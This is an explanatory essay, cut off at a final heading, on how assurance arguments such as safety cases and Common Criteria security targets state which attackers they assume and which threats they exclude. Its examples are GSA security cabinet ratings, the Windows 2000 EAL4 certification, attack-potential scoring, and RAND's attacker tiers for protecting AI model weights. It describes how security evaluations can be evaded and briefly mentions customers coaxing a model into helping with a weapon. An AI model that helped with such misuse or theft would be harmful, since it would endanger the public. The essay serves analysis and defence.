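# How assurance arguments record the attackers they assume and the threats they exclude

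## What an assurance argument must say about attackers

An assurance argument is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is secure or safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, operating systems and, more recently, AI models. One common form is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". Another is the security target, a document that states what one IT product is claimed to protect under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for security evaluation.

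The developer usually writes the argument before a major decision. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to a board deciding whether to release a product or a regulator deciding whether to license one. Sometimes the regulator also does the review. Reviewers are meant to treat the system as unsafe until the writer convinces them otherwise. Safety cases took hold after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics in industries such as energy and transport began to doubt the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. Critics of safety cases argue that good ones are so hard to write and review that the document can give false comfort.

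The phrase "in a given operational context" is important. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for writers of internet standards, observe that an attacker who is dedicated and well-resourced enough can defeat nearly every security system. An honest argument therefore has to exclude some attackers, and its writer chooses which ones.

### A cabinet rated in minutes

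The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, sets the requirements for the filing cabinets that hold classified papers. In a purchasing guide, GSA (2026) tells agencies and contractors to keep all classified national security information in GSA-approved, labelled equipment and to move anything stored elsewhere immediately.

The label on a cabinet's drawer gives its rating. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000), a specification since revised, rates a Class 5 cabinet as resisting surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and forced entry for 10 man-minutes. Surreptitious entry, such as working out the combination by manipulating the dial, leaves nothing that a qualified inspector could find. Covert entry does damage that the intruder can repair well enough to fool an ordinary user but not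 an inspector. In forced entry, the intruder does not care about leaving traces. The Class 6 label gives the same surreptitious and covert ratings and then "No forced entry requirement." The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a US military guide, lists the same ratings for the current revision.

An asset is something its owner values, such as the papers in the cabinet. A threat agent is a person, group or thing that could act against an asset, such as the thief. The operational environment is everything around the evaluated system, which for the cabinet includes the room, the alarm, the guards and the employee who knows the combination.

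An assumption is a statement that the argument takes as true without proving it. For example, GSA's definition of normal use assumes that the user sees and touches the cabinet's top and front, sees but does not touch the sides and back, and neither sees nor touches the base. The covert-entry rating depends on this assumption because a patched hole goes unnoticed only where nobody looks closely.

An exclusion is a threat or threat agent that the argument's claims do not cover. It is declared if the document states it and undeclared if the reader has to infer it. For example, the Class 6 label declares its exclusion in four words.

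The Class 5 label is harder to read correctly. In the section on test methods, GSA limits forced-entry testers to non-powered tools and to two people working at once. The rating therefore doesn't cover a thief with a battery-powered grinder, but the drawer carries no warning of this. Read literally, the rating's unit, the man-minute, is one person's work for one minute, so two thieves would use up ten man-minutes in five minutes, but the DoD Lock Program's table just gives "10 minutes". Class names for commercial safes are also easy to misread. In the burglary-resistance standard from UL (2009), a product-testing organisation, testers attack a Class TL-15 safe only on the door and front face, and a Class TL-15X6 safe on the door and body. The TL-15 rating therefore doesn't cover a thief who goes in through the back, and the class name indicates this only by lacking "X6".

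### Why an adversary changes the argument

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese engineering vocabulary, takes a distinction between safety and security from Bloomfield and Rushby's analysis of AI safety frameworks. In classical usage, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Misuse of AI does not fit neatly into either category, because the system harms the public but a hostile person initiates the harm. A misuse argument written as a safety case therefore uses a method developed around accidents.

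That method could treat the surroundings as given. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (Mühlberg, 2022) describes safety as controlling recognised hazards, mostly environmental conditions and human error, which engineers expect to stay within certain parameters. Engineers can measure the range of temperatures a processor will meet and design for it, and the weather does not change in response to the design. An intelligent adversary, however, acts outside the limits that the designers considered.

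*Validating Computer Security Methods* (2017) illustrates the difference between accidental and intentional threats with a botanist working in a wildlife park. Floods and tigers can both ruin the fieldwork, but only the tiger does so intentionally. If the botanist always stays near a safe truck, the tiger may learn to creep in between the botanist and the truck.

An attacker also changes how the probabilities of failure combine. Suppose a cabinet's lock sticks open one night in a thousand, and the guard independently misses a round one night in a thousand. By chance, both happen on about one night in a million, which might be acceptable in an analysis of accidents. But a thief who can try the lock and watch the guard can choose his night. If he can also distract the guard, he needs only a night when the lock sticks open, so the relevant figure is closer to one in a thousand.

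*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) observes that every branch of engineering guarantees a function on condition that the environment meets certain assumptions. This works while the environment is passive, but in security "the Environment actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". Formal proof doesn't solve this problem. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) explains that an attacker can violate a model's assumptions, or exploit a flaw at a lower level than the model covers, while every property of the model still holds. An attacker can therefore treat each listed assumption as a possible point of attack.

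### How a threat leaves the scope

A writer can exclude a threat by assuming that it will not occur. Rescorla and Korver give a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, two purposes: to identify the threats of concern and to rule others explicitly out of scope. For internet protocols, they assume that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between two computers but that nobody has compromised the computers themselves. They exclude compromised endpoints because defending against them is extraordinarily difficult, and they do not claim that compromise is rare. A reader who sees "we assume" can easily mistake a decision about feasibility for a prediction that the threat will not occur. Rescorla and Korver add that designers can still limit the damage when an endpoint is compromised, so an excluded threat may deserve some engineering work.

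A writer can also make a customer, a deployer or the state responsible for a threat, which creates a transferred obligation. US storage rules do this for the cabinets. Under eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, an agency that keeps Top Secret papers in an approved container must also have it inspected every two hours, have an alarm with responders arriving within 15 minutes, or have layered security around the area together with a lock of a specified type. Guards are then partly responsible for stopping the thief with the grinder. But a Class 5 cabinet resists hand tools for only ten man-minutes, and a Class 6 cabinet has no forced-entry time, so for guards who take 15 minutes to arrive in time, the alarm has to sound well before the thief reaches the drawer.

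The same rule requires none of these extra controls for Secret papers in an approved container. The Class 6 rating does not cover forced entry, and the storage rule makes no one specifically responsible for it, beyond a general duty to deter and detect unauthorised access.

A writer may exclude a threat after judging that it is too unlikely or that the system does not affect it. In a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument can leave out a threat that adds almost nothing to that total, and a reviewer has a number to dispute. A threat can also be likely but unaffected by the system. An employee who knows the combination to a safe may well steal the papers inside, but thicker steel would not change the odds. For AI systems the corresponding idea is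 uplift, the added chance or scale of harm that an attacker gains from using the system. An attacker who would do equally well without the system gets no uplift. Both judgements are claims about what attackers do and need evidence, which a writer can avoid supplying by phrasing them as assumptions.

Finally, a threat can be missing because nobody mentions it. GSA's 2000 specification doesn't mention an intruder who threatens an employee to get the combination. A reader cannot tell whether GSA dismissed that attacker, expected guards to stop him or forgot him. The specification barely mentions theft of the whole cabinet. One portable Class 6 model weighs at most 138 pounds and has two carrying handles, which GSA notes, in the clause describing them, are not intended to provide security against unauthorised removal.

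These routes overlap in practice. In one Common Criteria example, the operational environment must ensure that administrators do not behave maliciously. The customer might do this by writing penalties into contracts, but the evaluators do not check. They treat the requirement as an assumption, which leaves the customer with a duty it may not have read about.

### Five questions for any exclusion

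A reader can examine any exclusion by asking who is excluded, where the document says so, on what grounds, who becomes responsible for the threat, and what a reviewer would need in order to object.

The place where an exclusion is recorded matters because a buyer reads what is written in the drawer, while a laboratory reads the test methods. The grounds for the exclusion matter because they fail in different ways. A record of break-ins undermines "too unlikely", and a new defence undermines "too difficult". Neither affects "someone else's job", which fails when that person is absent or unaware of it. A limit that someone can check helps a reviewer a great deal. The assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allow for a stated amount of improvement in the AI system after release, including a year's expected progress in prompting and supporting software. Once that allowance is used up, the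 developer must prepare a new safety case. By contrast, the assumption that users will not write down their passwords, which Common Criteria offers as an example, includes no point at which anyone must review it.

Applied to the cabinets, the questions give these answers:

| Question | Class 5 cabinet | Class 6 cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded? | Anyone forcing entry with powered tools | Anyone forcing entry |
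| Where does the document say so? | In the test methods, not on the label | On the label |
| On what grounds? | None stated | None stated |
| Who inherits the threat? | The agency, with specific extra controls only for Top Secret papers | The same |
| What would a reviewer need? | The full specification, and facts about the tools thieves carry | Facts about how often thieves force such cabinets, and what they would gain |

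A reader can guess at the missing grounds. According to the DoD Lock Program, Class 6 cabinets typically hold documents, while a variant of Class 5 made only for weapons has only a forced-entry rating. This would make sense if the main worry about documents is that someone will read them unnoticed, and about weapons that someone will take them. A reviewer who wanted to dispute the reasoning would first have to reconstruct it in this way.

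### Contesting the evidence and contesting the scope

Under Common Criteria, the owner of an asset should defend two propositions: that the security controls work as specified, and that, if they do, they counter the threats. A reviewer can challenge either proposition with tests and analysis. Both challenges concern the evidence and reasoning offered for a fixed list of threats.

The list itself, however, is part of what the standard calls the security problem definition, along with the assumptions and the organisation's own security policies. The standard treats this definition as "axiomatic", meaning that how it was derived is outside the standard's scope. Evaluators take the assumptions as true and do not test them. The standard does warn that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of the definition, and it notes that evaluation can help to expose unrealistic assumptions.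 An evaluator can therefore object to an assumption that no real site could meet, but a reviewer who thinks that the list omits an important attacker has much less basis for objecting.

The cabinet specification deals with objections to the evidence and objections to the scope in separate clauses. If a tester opens a Class 5 cabinet with a crowbar in eight man-minutes, the result challenges the evidence. The government keeps testing approved cabinets, and GSA removes a cabinet from the list of qualified products if anyone develops an entry technique "within the framework of the specification" that affects its security. If a critic opens the same cabinet with a grinder in two minutes, the cabinet has not failed, because the grinder is outside that framework. The critic is objecting to the scope, and the remedy is to change the specification, after which manufacturers must modify any affected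 cabinet and have it requalified. The first page gives an address for suggested additions and deletions, though no clause obliges GSA to answer them.

Different people have to answer the two objections, using different facts. A manufacturer can respond to the crowbar result by using better steel. The other objection depends on which tools thieves carry and whether the guards arrive in time, which no test of a cabinet can show, and only the body that set the scope can act on the answer.

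Secrecy can make it harder to record which attackers an argument assumes and which threats it excludes. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) points out that a transparent safety argument also shows attackers the system's weaknesses. GSA reserves the right to test combination locks against standards that it discloses only to qualified suppliers and federal staff who need to know. An outsider who finds a new way to open the lock may be unable to learn whether those standards already cover it. But whoever writes the argument can withhold the details of an attack and still disclose that a class of attacker is excluded. GSA has the words "No forced entry requirement" fixed to the outside of the drawer, even though they are of some use to a thief.

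## The Windows 2000 certificate and its assumption of friendly users

In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme that oversees commercial security evaluations. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far. Within days a security researcher wrote that the certificate confirmed how insecure Windows was. The dispute was largely about assumptions about users and networks that Microsoft's announcement did not mention.

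Under the US scheme, a developer pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and NIAP assigns validators to monitor the laboratory's work. For Windows 2000, the laboratory belonged to the contractor SAIC, and the validators came from the Aerospace Corporation. SAIC also prepared the security target for Microsoft, so the same company documented the evaluation's scope and carried out the evaluation.

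### How a security target states its problem

The security problem definition starts with threats, which Common Criteria defines as adverse actions that a threat agent performs on an asset. The writer can describe the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. In one Common Criteria example, a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment remotely copies confidential files from a company network.

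SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists nine threats. In one, the agent is an unauthorised user who tampers with the audit log (the computer's record of who did what). SAIC mostly describes the agents by whether they are authorised, and gives no skill level or budget for any of them. Only one is explicitly malicious, a "hostile entity" that imitates the system at login to collect passwords.

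An organisational security policy is a rule that the organisation running the system, or a legislator or regulator, imposes on it. Windows 2000, for example, had to enforce a "need to know" policy, which limits protected information to authorised users who need it. Assumptions describe the physical premises, people and connections around the product. One example in the standard is that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

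The writer then divides the security objectives into those for the product and those for its operational environment, meaning the customer's premises, staff and other equipment. A table traces every objective to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and every threat, policy and assumption to at least one objective. The writer must justify each link. Product objectives cannot trace to assumptions, so only the environment can make an assumption true.

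Finally, the writer translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, using a standard vocabulary that lets buyers compare products, and adds assurance requirements, which set out how evaluators will check them. The environment's objectives need no such translation because nobody evaluates the environment. Three lines of reasoning from the Windows 2000 security target show the difference:

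| Part of the problem | Objective | Who must achieve it | What evaluators check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: an unauthorised user tampers with the audit log | Protect audit information | Windows | Whether Windows prevents unauthorised changes and the loss of records when the log is full |
| Policy: need to know | Control access by user identity | Windows | Whether Windows applies its access rules |
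| Assumption: all connected systems have the same management | Install, manage and operate the system securely | The customer | Nothing |

### What evaluators do with an assumption

The standard lets a writer make assumptions only about the product's environment, because evaluators do not test assumptions. If a writer could assume that the product resists attack, evaluators would have no claims about the product left to check.

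The result of an evaluation is therefore conditional. If the product meets its requirements and the customer achieves the objectives for the environment, there is assurance that the product and environment together counter the listed threats. The laboratory checks only whether the product meets its requirements. If a customer installs the product in an environment that does not match the assumptions, the product may be unable to provide all of its security functions.

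Customers can check their own environment by other means. The standard gives the example of an operating system whose security target requires the environment to let outsiders in only through a file-transfer protocol. The customer can buy a separately evaluated firewall and configure it to enforce that requirement. This works only if someone working for the customer has read the requirement and understood that it calls for a firewall.

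### What the documents assumed about people and networks

Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). A protection profile is a reusable statement of the security problem and requirements for a class of products. The National Security Agency, which also runs the US evaluation scheme jointly with the national standards institute, derived this one from C2, a class of requirements in a Defense Department standard of December 1985.

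In the profile's overview, NSA describes it as suitable for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It adds that the profile is not intended for determined attacks by "hostile and well funded attackers" and does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. NSA states these exclusions plainly, but the profile contains no list of threats. NSA derived all the product's objectives from three policies: that only authorised users get in, that they see only what they need to know, and that they are accountable for what they do.

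SAIC added the nine threats and copied the profile's seven assumptions. Under these assumptions, authorised users are "expected to act in a cooperating manner in a benign environment", and administrators are "not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile". Any other systems that Windows communicates with are "under the same management control" and subject to the same security policy. But SAIC left NSA's sentence about hostile and well-funded attackers out of the security target's introduction and its chapter on the security environment. Readers of those chapters must infer from the assumptions that such attackers are excluded, or consult the profile.

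NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the users differently. It also refers to a "relatively benign environment", but in the sense that all the information on the system is equally sensitive and every user has clearance for it. The users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to get around the security controls. This description fits the product better than SAIC's wording, since cooperative users would have little need for access controls and an audit log.

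The difference matters because SAIC also used the assumption of cooperative users to justify the depth of the evaluation. It argued that good commercial development practices were sufficient given that users cooperate, administrators are not hostile, and the computers are physically protected and properly configured. The assumption therefore excluded an attacker and also supported a less demanding evaluation. A reviewer who accepted NIAP's description of the users could reasonably ask whether the chosen evaluation level was still high enough.

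An assumption can also affect how evaluators treat known flaws. The profile requires the developer to show that nobody can exploit any identified vulnerability "in the intended environment". If every machine in that environment is under the same management, a developer could argue that nobody there can exploit a flaw reachable only from a hostile machine. The flaw would remain in the product, and a customer with an ordinary Internet connection would be exposed to it.

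### What level 4 measured

An evaluation assurance level (EAL), numbered from 1 to 7, is a package of assurance requirements. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification, written for customers, correctly explains that a higher level means more confidence that the security functions work. A higher level does not mean that the product has more security functions, or that the profile's assumptions are closer to a buyer's circumstances.

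Windows 2000 was rated EAL4 "augmented" with a requirement for systematic procedures to correct security flaws. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004), a blog post defending the standard, quotes the official methodology on what this level involves. Evaluators analyse the product's specification, guidance and design, and a sample of its code. They test some of the security functions themselves, confirm some of the developer's test results and search for vulnerabilities. The search must show that the product resists attackers with "low attack potential", a grade of attacker capability set by a scoring scheme.

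According to NIAP, SAIC ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (a server that manages accounts for a network), and wrote extra tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate. This is reasonable evidence that the listed functions worked as specified. It is much weaker evidence that the system could resist skilled attackers, even ones inside the assumed environment, because the vulnerability search only had to cover attackers of low capability.

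Microsoft had little practical reason to seek a rating above EAL4. NIAP's commercial laboratories evaluated products only from EAL1 to EAL4, and a message in the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure* points out that international agreements to recognise other countries' certificates also stopped at EAL4.

NSA had set its profile at EAL3, and Hughes (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, wrote that the documentation seemed inconsistent. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in the same thread. He believed that EAL3 was the highest level the profile could support and could not see how an EAL4 result "could properly have been issued", though he warned readers not to jump to conclusions (Shapiro, 2002). NSA's wording is weaker than he remembered. It calls EAL3 the "most appropriate" level for a moderate risk and does not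 describe it as a maximum. In another message, Shapiro explained that EAL4 also requires evaluators to examine the design documents and check them against the profile's requirements. The assumptions about users, administrators and networks were the same at either level.

### Shapiro's criticism and the reply

Shapiro argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an assurance level means nothing without the profile beside it. Suppose a customer needs software that always paints the screen black. A developer could write a program that reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4. The certificate would be accurate even though the program was wrong for the customer. Shapiro therefore wanted people to write the Windows rating as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials first.

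He then translated the profile's overview into advice: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also advised customers to install software only from developers they completely trusted, and to expect a hostile employee to succeed. He argued that a higher assurance level would not help, because it would only increase confidence that Windows met inadequate requirements. He acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux were no better.

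The advice about the Internet follows from the assumption about connected systems. The advice about e-mail has some support, since SAIC excluded e-mail services, web-based applications and firewall functions from the evaluation, but this means only that the certificate provides no evidence about them. The evaluation also cannot support the opening claim of Shapiro's essay, that the certification confirms that Windows security is "hopelessly inadequate". SAIC did not evaluate Windows against a hostile network, so its results cannot show that Windows would fail on one.

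He was also wrong to write that evaluators at EAL4 inspect "essentially none" of the code. Jarvis points out that they must examine a sample and keep extending it until they are satisfied. Microsoft overstated the inspection in its announcement, crediting SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

On the main point, Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements could not protect a computer connected to the Internet, but he said no one had claimed they could. In his view, the security target exists to set the scope of the evaluation, and buyers should compare it with a list of what they need. He argued that the framework is not at fault if buyers choose products by assurance level alone.

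The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002), published two days after Microsoft's announcement, is good evidence that an informed reader could find the limits. It quoted the assumption about connected systems and explained that anything Windows communicated with had to be, in effect, part of the evaluated system, so adding a computer with a different operating system would put the customer outside the certificate's terms. An anonymous security professional had pointed the journalists to the text and told them that the assumed set-up was "a far cry from most installations".

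The reply is less convincing for ordinary buyers. Jarvis concedes that someone who does not understand the profile will not understand a security target based on it, so a buyer has to understand both, and the security target alone is 124 pages long. He also describes a US policy from January 2000 that required products handling national security information to undergo evaluation. A purchasing officer following that policy could confirm that a product had been evaluated without opening either document.

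Jarvis added that he hoped Microsoft had not claimed protection on the Internet. The announcement contains no such claim, but its "real-world" scenarios include virtual private networks, which companies often use to carry private traffic over public lines. The corresponding objective in the security target covers only data moving between parts of the evaluated system, so a buyer could easily take the announcement to mean more than the objective covers.

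### Following one attacker through the documents

Suppose an attacker on the Internet sends malicious traffic to a company's Windows 2000 server. The company does not manage the attacker's computer, so the attack can happen only where the assumption about connected systems is false. In the same assumption, SAIC also states that the security target has no requirements dealing with the need to trust external systems, which puts this attacker out of scope.

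The tracing table links that assumption to the environment objective O.INSTALL, which requires the people responsible for the system to ensure that its delivery, installation, management and operation maintain the security objectives. SAIC justifies this by saying that a competent and security-aware person will run the system according to the documentation. Neither the objective nor the justification mentions networks. The obligation to keep hostile machines away from the server has passed to the company, but the sentence that imposes it reads like general advice to administer the server well.

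SAIC links the assumption of cooperative users just as loosely to an objective that users protect their passwords and other credentials. An employee can guard a password carefully and still copy files to sell to a competitor. Both links come from the table in NSA's profile, so other products that used the profile could inherit them.

The administrator's guide is somewhat more helpful. Administrators who read Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* closely can learn that they should make sure the environment meets the assumptions. The chapter reprints the assumption about connected systems in full, but it does not suggest a firewall, a separate network or any other measure that would make it true. The chapter also includes an assumption missing from the security target's own list, that the hardware will allow only the evaluated system to start. The Register took this to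 mean that the computer must not be able to start from a floppy disk or CD.

According to Microsoft's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the fourth chapter covers measures for the environment. That chapter, *Chapter 4. External Security Measures*, has three sentences. The first two state that the security target contains no requirements for the environment and that secure operation therefore "does not depend on any requirements being met by the environment". The third refers back to the assumptions in chapter 3. Microsoft may have meant "requirements" in a technical sense, because security targets can include formal requirements for surrounding IT equipment. In ordinary English, though, chapter 4 means that administrators have nothing to do outside the computer, while according to chapter 3 they must make sure that the whole network has one management.

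The 2022 edition of Common Criteria requires a product's guidance to fully reflect the environment objectives, and evaluators assess whether it does. The Windows 2000 evaluation used a 1999 edition. The newer rule might not have helped this administrator, because the objective no longer mentioned the network, and a guide could fully reflect it without mentioning the Internet.

### What a buyer would miss

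A buyer who looked up the certificate would have seen very little of this. *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, a page in the sec-certs database of certified products, lists the manufacturer, the dates, the level ("EAL4+") and product categories that include network management and virtual private networks. The page has no main field for assumptions, and its protection profile field is empty.

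| Document | What it contains about attackers on outside networks |
|---|---|
| Certificate entry | Nothing in its main fields |
| Microsoft's announcement | Nothing about the exclusion |
| NIAP's report | An assumption that the whole network has a single management |
| Security target | The same assumption, and a note that firewall functions are outside the evaluation |
| Protection profile | The same assumption, and a statement that the profile is not meant for hostile, well-funded attackers |
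| Administrator's guide | An instruction to make the assumption true, then a statement that security depends on no environment requirements |

The clearest statement of the exclusion is therefore in the profile, which NSA published three years before the certificate. It does not mention Windows. A buyer starting from the certificate would have to find the security target, see which profile it used and then look up that profile.

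A buyer who noticed the exclusion and disagreed with it would have had few ways to object. SAIC's task was to check Windows against the security target, and NIAP's was to check SAIC's work. NIAP's report records no evaluator comments. NSA did give an address for comments on the profile, and the profile's revision history mentions changes made after an external review. The changes it lists concern the layout of a table, the choice and placement of requirements, and the wording of one objective, but not the assumptions.

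The NSA gives no specific reason for assuming that every connected system has the same management. Shapiro suggested that the profile's description of the risk as "moderate" dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the Internet, and that readers should take it to mean "low". If he was right, a survey of how customers connected their machines would have supported a strong objection to the scope.

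The assumption remained in use after it was disputed. In December 2005, Microsoft (2005) announced certificates for six more Windows products at the same level, and TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) responded by quoting the profile's single-management condition. The US scheme listed the profile until December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

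## Schemes that rank attackers by capability

The laboratory that evaluated Windows 2000 only had to show that the product resisted attackers with "low attack potential". That grade is a capability tier, a named level in a scheme that ranks attackers by skill, resources, access or similar factors. Tiers let a writer replace "secure" with "secure against attackers up to this level", a claim that doesn't cover more capable attackers. A reader who knows the scheme can then identify the excluded attackers without inferring them from an assumption about friendly users. This works only if the scheme ranks attackers sensibly.

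### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Evaluators who follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) score each possible attack on a product rather than the attacker. They add up points for five things the attack requires: time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment. Time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general technical skill, while knowledge means information about the particular product. The window of opportunity is the amount of access, or the number of copies of the product, that the attacker needs.

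| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

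These are the 2022 values. A newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026.

Suppose a burglar wants to open an office's electronic locks by attacking the controller that runs them. She is an expert (6 points) and needs five weeks to find a flaw in the controller's software and write a program that exploits it (7). She relies on an installer's manual that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it restricted knowledge (3). She has to connect to the controller for one afternoon (1) and uses an ordinary laptop and free software (0), so her attack scores 17 in total.

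The evaluators then look up the score. Each product claims one of five vulnerability analysis levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and a successful attack rules out some of them:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
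| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product at VAN.3 must resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, but the burglar's attack requires Moderate potential. The controller can therefore pass at VAN.3 even though the evaluators know the attack works. They call the flaw a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit. If the manufacturer had claimed VAN.4, the controller would have failed because of the same attack.

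A reviewer can dispute the evidence for this result or the scope of the claim. She might show that a merely proficient attacker could do the work in two weeks, which would lower the score to 9 and fail the controller at every level. The evaluators would have to deal with that objection to the evidence. Or she might accept the 17 points but argue that offices do face expert burglars, so VAN.3 was the wrong level to claim. The writer of the security target or protection profile chooses that level after a risk assessment, which falls outside the Common Criteria standard.

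Evaluators can also remove an attack from consideration by rating its window of opportunity as "none". In the methodology's example, regular patrols would catch an intruder before he had spent the two weeks with the product that the attack requires. An assumption about guards then takes the place of several points in the attack's rating, and the customer has to supply the guards. Under Common Criteria, evaluators cannot use this option for a product that attackers can reach over a network or one whose physical surroundings are unknown.

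### How far to trust the points

Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its own worked example is slightly inconsistent with them. A terminal accepts pass numbers of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which in the worst case leaves 5,026 possibilities. Because the terminal locks after repeated failures, an attacker can try only 60 numbers an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. Common Criteria gives this attack 1 point and describes it as below Basic. Under its tables, the attack should score 2, with 1 point for taking between a day and a week and 1 for easy access. Basic starts at 0, so neither score is below Basic. The product would fail with either score.

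What the band names mean also depends on the table. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general table with the one for smart cards. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body for secure devices. Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then add the scores. In the smart-card table, a product needs 16 points to count as resistant to Basic attackers and 31 for High ones. According to O'Donoghue, evaluators also apply this table to products it was never meant for, because few other accepted methods exist. Smart cards mostly face physical attacks, but the greater worry for connected devices is a remote attack that someone can repeat on thousands of them.

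Adding points is especially awkward when an attack has several stages. O'Donoghue describes a real attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip that used four vulnerabilities in sequence. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for the finding phase, yet successful remote attacks of this kind are rare, and nearly all need several flaws. Scoring each flaw separately would make the whole attack look easier than it is. Common Criteria also warns of the opposite error, because flaws that look hard to exploit individually can be easier to exploit in combination, so evaluators have to judge which case applies.

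### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, ranks attackers for the narrower purpose of protecting a model's weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The report defines five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and a security level to match each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

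| Category | Comparable effort | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
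| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5 |

RAND makes weaker claims for its higher security levels. It says that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs and that an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. For SL5, it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority state operations. RAND adds that nobody can currently achieve SL5.

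To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 methods of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each category of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence against a method in the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that method. This produced a list of measures for each level. SL3, for example, requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

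The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The evidence is therefore weakest for the levels meant to stop the most dangerous attackers.

A tier also describes the strength of one attempt and leaves out the number of attempts. RAND scores the feasibility of a single operation and notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. This is a serious qualification to SL4, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, though not all against one company.

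The names of RAND's levels do not reflect some of its exclusions. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government stealing in secret. It warns, in the last of its cautions about its estimates, that defence would be much harder for a company whose own government used its domestic powers against it. RAND also excludes misuse of a model through its normal public interface. A company could reach SL5 without showing that it can stop a paying customer from persuading the model to help with a weapon.

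RAND presents the levels as a way to relate security measures to likely results and leaves others to decide which level a company needs. A company that claims SL3 has declared that it excludes state operations, but it still has to explain why excluding them is acceptable.

### Four levels for industrial control systems

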